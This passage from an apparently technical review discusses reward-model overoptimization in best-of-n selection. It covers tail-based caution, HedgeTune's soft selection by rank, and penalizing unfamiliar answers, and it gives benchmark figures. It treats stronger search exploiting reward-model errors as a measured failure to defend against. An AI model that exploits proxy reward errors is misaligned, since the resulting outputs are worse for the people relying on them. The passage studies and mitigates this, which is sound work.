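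Yano and colleagues point out that heavy tails are harmless when they come from correct answers. A method that treats every heavy tail as a reason for caution would therefore give up real gains.

*Best-of-Tails* can still be useful despite this objection. If the errors are independent of a bounded goal, a heavy tail in the scores must come from the errors, and caution is the correct response. The reported improvements suggest that the scores contain some useful information in practice. The poor AUC also does not directly test the method, because the spread of the highest scores is a different measure from the Hill estimate. Gui and colleagues could not run *Best-of-Tails* on their benchmark because its scores lacked the normalization the method requires. But a developer who relies on the scores alone takes for granted that the right and wrong answers fit the method's assumptions, which can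 only be checked with labels.

### Tuning the strength of selection

HedgeTune, a procedure by Khalaf and colleagues, uses labels once, for calibration before use. The labels can come from people or from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every answer. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and uses the turning-point equation for best-of-n to find the n at which the average goal value stops rising.

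It can also tune a softer form of selection that draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the answer's rank from 0 to 1. When λ is 0, every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches best-of-n. Raising λ increases the average goal value until the covariance between rank and goal among the selected answers falls to zero, so the best λ is at that point. A tuned λ can therefore use a large n with less exposure than best-of-n to the very highest-ranked answers.

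Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt, with a proxy that matched the goal except in the top 5% of scores, where a higher score meant a worse answer. From about n = 50, soft selection with the best λ gave an average goal value about 10% higher than best-of-n. At n = 50, best-of-n has a 92% chance of drawing at least one answer from that top 5%. They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, and for the small models that led to overoptimization, they found suitable settings. Where the proxy conflicted with the goal throughout, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the proxy.

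The procedure assumes that the average goal has at most one turning point, but it can have several. Solving the equation may then return a minimum or a peak that isn't the highest. Calculating the average goal at every n in the calibration data avoids this problem and takes little extra work.

Gui and colleagues tried a similar soft selection by rank on their 65 pairs, choosing λ on half of the questions and testing it on the other half. Soft selection raised accuracy by 0.68 points on average and the hard cap by 0.85, a difference that was not statistically clear. On the six failing pairs, both methods raised accuracy by 9.2 points. Having labels to set either method thus mattered much more than the choice between them.

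### Marking down unfamiliar answers

A limit on n treats all high-scoring answers alike. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the scores of answers that look unfamiliar, on the theory that reward models make their worst errors on such answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers. Its predictions are poor for answers unlike those it has seen, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score and selects the answer with the highest adjusted score. Training the network requires example answers but no judgments of their quality.

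In the main test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered three sets of reasoning problems, and an OpenAssistant reward model chose among up to 512 answers. The network had trained only on the first set, GSM8K. Each table entry gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) |
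|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and reduced it on the other two sets. This supports the view that the reward model's errors depend on the kind of answer, and that the largest occur on unusual ones.

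More surprisingly, the middle row shows that on two of the three sets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward score worked better than combining familiarity with the score. On those sets, the reward score made selection worse, and part of the method's success came from giving it less influence. The results might be less impressive with a more accurate reward model.

Accuracy also depends on the strength of the penalty. On GSM8K at n = 512, it was 71.2% with no penalty, 76.0% when the penalty had 40% of the weight, 81.0% at 80%, and 79.8% at 100%. A developer would need some labelled answers to find the best setting. The method also can't correct errors on familiar answers, and it will penalize excellent answers that are unusual.

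### How much a clean test can guarantee

These measurements cannot show that a reward model is safe at a larger n than the data cover. Gui and colleagues proved that for any curve of expected goal against n, any largest tested n and any tolerance, there is another curve that stays within that tolerance of the first up to the largest tested n but eventually loses all the benefit of selection.

A rare enough defect stays hidden until n is large enough that a search will probably find it. On the benchmark with 32 answers per question, for example, a defect that greatly inflates the score of one answer in 3,200 would change accuracy by at most one percentage point.

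The same reasoning gives a rough guide to how large a test has to be. Suppose someone checks 10,000 answers to a question and finds none that the reward model badly overrates. We can then be 95% confident that such answers make up less than three in 10,000. In the worst case, any one of them would win the search, so keeping the chance of drawing one below 1% limits n to about 33. The test therefore has to be roughly 300 times larger than the search. Justifying a larger search with the same test requires an assumption about the part of the tail it didn't measure.

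Even within the tested range, a limit applies only to the language model that wrote the answers. On the Python problems, the tail excess for Eurus was +13.0 points when Llama 3 wrote the programs and −12.7 points when Claude 3 Haiku did. By n = 32, accuracy had fallen by 1.1 points for Llama 3 and 17.8 points for Claude. Developers would therefore have to measure the tail again whenever they change the language model. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because it changes the model at every step.
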